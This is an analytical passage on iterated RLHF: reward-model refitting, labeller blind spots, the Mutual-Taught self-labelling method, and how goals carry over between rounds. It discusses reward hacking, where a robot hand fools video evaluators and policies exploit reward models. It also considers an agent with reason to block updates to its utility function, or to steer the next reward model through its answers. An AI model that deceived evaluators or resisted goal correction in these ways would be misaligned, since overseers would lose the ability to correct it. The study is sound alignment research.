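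The study also provides little evidence about outgrown concepts. In the best runs, the policy restarted from its original weights in each of the four rounds, so it could not build up new distinctions from one round to the next. Every reward model started from the same small pretrained network, so it could learn anything new only from the labels. A better test would keep training one policy for many rounds, keep its answers varied, and compare two reward models fitted to the same labels. One would start from the original small network and the other from the current policy, much as Meta started its reward models from chat checkpoints. If only the second kept up with the policy, the original network's features would probably explain why the first did not.

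Retraining in rounds can settle on a bad evaluator. Wolf and colleagues relate iterated RLHF to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if refitting it to the answers of a policy trained against it would produce the same reward model. Known results guarantee steady convergence to a stable reward model only if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's answers. PPO often violates this condition. In the proof example, a stable reward model could be badly wrong if the policy switched from proofs to honest partial answers, leaving no new proofs to label.

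### What labellers can tell apart

A gold model is an unusually convenient labeller because it applies the same standard in every round and its labels are correct by definition. Human labellers can misjudge answers, and if they all make the same mistake, a new batch of labels will contain it too.

In an early example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball while evaluators watched on video. The hand sometimes got their approval by moving in front of the ball so that it only seemed to be holding it. Evaluators making more comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the trick again.

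Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical account of such mistakes. They assume that a person cares about a set of features, each with a worth R. The true value of a piece of behaviour x is

G(x) = Σ (strength of the feature in x) × R(feature).

The person's feedback gives each feature the same worth, but uses the strength the person believes the feature has instead of its true strength. In the robot example, people correctly valued grasping but believed the robot had grasped the object when it had not.

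Some changes to the worths would change the true value of some behaviour without changing any feedback. Lang and Forré call the resulting uncertainty about true value the ambiguity. For example, if reviewers never believe that any code they see has a security hole, their feedback is compatible with any worth for security holes, including a positive one.

A version of their example with invented numbers shows what developers would infer. Suppose a reviewer gives valid code 3 points and subtracts 5 for a security hole. The reviewer misses the hole in one valid program and gives it 3. In some cases, the reviewer also sees a second valid program with a hole, notices the hole and gives the program −2. The developers already know from other programs that validity is worth 3 points.

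| Programs with a hole | Developers match scores to what the code contains | Developers match scores to what the reviewer believed |
|---|---|---|
| One, missed | A hole seems to be worth 0 | Its worth could be anything |
| One missed, one noticed | A hole seems to be worth −2.5 | A hole is worth −5, which is correct |

In the lower left cell, two programs with the same features have scores of 3 and −2. The best fit is their average, 0.5, which is 2.5 below the value of valid code. An ordinary reward model whose features can detect the hole is in this position. It penalizes holes only half as much as the reviewer does. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not correct this.

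A further round of labelling therefore helps only if reviewers notice the flaw in at least some of the new answers. Reviewers may notice flaws less often as a policy improves, because its remaining mistakes tend to be subtler. This suggests a second reason to pool the batches, which Wolf and colleagues' gold model could not reveal. Early batches contain crude flaws that people caught, and a reward model may generalise from them to subtler ones. But if people approve enough answers with subtle flaws in later batches, those labels will teach the reward model to accept such flaws.

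The right-hand column requires developers to know what reviewers believed, which is difficult. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal features in place of the human ones. Developers would not have to identify the human features, as long as some linear map could translate the model's features into them. The same map would also have to translate a simulation of the reviewer's beliefs. Proposals for this simulation include prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator and using an earlier checkpoint of the same model, in the hope that it has blind spots similar to a person's.

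The second idea deliberately uses an outdated model. It is also vulnerable to representation drift, because one map has to work on the activations of both checkpoints, though the probe experiments suggest that this might be possible. Lang and Forré's work is purely theoretical, and they describe the simulation of human beliefs as the most speculative part of their proposal.

### Labels without people

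If a policy can recognise differences that its labellers miss, developers might try to get the labels from the models themselves. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. They train the policy against the current reward model, then have the old and new policies answer the same prompts. They label the new policy's answer as the better one in each pair and retrain the reward model on these pairs, mixed with pairs that the original reward model had labelled.

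Their policy and reward model each had 8 billion parameters. They trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reinforcement learning step. GPT-4 judged the answers for the results in the table, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are again length-controlled.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
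|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Two rounds of Mutual-Taught | 54.1% | 38.4% |

The reward model also improved on an outside measure, RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. Its average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, and nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. When Shi and colleagues used the retrained reward model to train Mistral 7B, a policy from another company, the policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 46.8%, compared with 42.0% with the original reward model.

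These gains are hard to explain if retraining only repeated the reward model's earlier judgments. The rule can contradict those judgments, since it labels the newer answer as better in some pairs where the old reward model scored the older one slightly higher. Shi and colleagues think reasoning improved most because the policy was already relatively strong there and so produced better training pairs. If so, the policy passed some of its knowledge to its evaluator without new human labels. The reward model may also have represented the relevant differences already and learned to give them more weight, as the large models in Burns and colleagues' experiments seemed able to do.

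Mutual-Taught's rule that newer answers are better fails when the policy overoptimises. A person or a gold model would then prefer the older answers, but Mutual-Taught would train the reward model to overrate the newer ones even more.

The method's safeguards all use the reward model's scores, so they offer little protection against answers that get high scores by exploiting it. Shi and colleagues choose the policy checkpoint whose answers most often outscore the previous policy's, and stop if they do so less than 60% of the time. They discard a training pair only when the reward model scores the older answer at least one standard deviation higher.

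Two rounds may be too few for such errors to build up. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the rounds continue without limit. When they repeated the whole procedure once, both models improved again. The earlier models only produced training data for the repeat, and the new ones started from the original weights. Wolf and colleagues' most reliable policies restarted in the same way, which at least keeps a policy's loss of variety from building up over the rounds.

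Retraining the reward model also required a mix of preference data. Using only pairs labelled by the original reward model lowered the policy's win rates by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. Using only new-versus-old pairs lowered them less, but made the reward model slightly less accurate. Shi and colleagues suggest that the original labels keep the reward model from losing what it had learned, while the new pairs help it adapt to the changing policy.

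*The Flip Side of RLHF* and R2M take their labels directly from the reward model's scores, so they have less outside information. Cooper and ECHO avoid this problem because a checking program and a fixed scorer determine what counts as success. For tasks without such a check, the policy and the reward model can drift together, so agreement between them is not reassuring. A few hundred human labels kept out of training would be a better test, provided the labellers could recognise the errors.

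### Translating the goal or replacing it

In de Blanc's setting, an agent that adopts a new ontology has to translate its old goal into that ontology before it can plan. Retraining a reward model does not usually involve translating the old reward function. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, every new reward model began with a randomly initialised output layer, and only the labels and their source connected one round's goal to the next.

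Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent whose goal persists in a similar way. The agent learns a model of its environment, and a fixed procedure turns that model into a utility function:

utility function = procedure(world model).

The procedure might assign 1 to outcomes in which John Smith is healthy and 0 to all others. To use it, the agent has to find whatever in its world model corresponds to John Smith and his health. When the agent learns a better model, it runs the procedure again and gets a new utility function. The procedure stays the same even if the new function shares nothing with the old one.

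De Blanc's problem can still arise inside the procedure. Hibbard notes that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once, and leaves the designers to write one that is flexible enough. For a reward model, the procedure is to show answers to certain people and fit a network to their choices. This always produces a score, so if those people cannot see the relevant difference between answers, the procedure misses part of the goal without giving any sign of it.

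Hibbard argues that an agent should recompute its utility function as its knowledge and computing power grow, because any world model is an approximation. But an agent that maximises its current function may have reason to prevent the update, since the next function might rank its plans lower. Hibbard's first remedy uses two agents. One learns the world model without acting, and the other starts to act only after the designers judge the model accurate enough.

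In iterated RLHF, developers refit the reward model, so the policy cannot simply refuse the change. A policy that had come to value its current score could still influence the next reward model through the answers it produces for labelling. Nothing in Wolf and colleagues' experiment suggests that their small policies did this.

People's values change too, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving the old ones. But an agent that followed every change could raise its score by making people easier to please. Hibbard's agent therefore judges a plan by the values people hold now, not the values they would hold after the plan had affected them. A later version also checks past actions. The strictest form of this check sets utility to zero if people at any later time value an action's results more highly than people did just before the action.

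Developers could adapt this check for reward models. After each refit, they would use both the previous reward model and the new one to compare the old policy's answers with the new policy's. If the new reward model scores the new policy's answers higher by a much wider margin than the previous one does, it may have learned something, or it may have adapted to the policy's tendencies. Mutual-Taught would often be flagged, because it trains the reward model to score the newer answers higher. A strict version of the check would also reject good changes, such as labellers learning to appreciate a proof they previously failed to follow.

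Armstrong's test for an acceptable successor instead requires the new reward function to agree with the old one wherever the old one applied. Pooling the batches pushes a reward model towards this agreement because the old labels stay in its training data. A reward model fitted only to the latest batch has no such constraint. By this standard, pooling is closer to translating the old goal, while using only the latest batch is closer to replacing it.

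Translation also preserves old mistakes. The reviewer who missed the security hole would presumably want that label corrected, but a faithfully translated reward model would reproduce it. Developers could find such cases by having people relabel a sample of old answers in every round. If the labellers repeat their earlier verdicts and the new reward model's scores conflict with them, the model has lost part of the old goal. If the labellers change their verdicts, developers have to find out whether they now understand the answers better or have only grown used to the policy's writing style.
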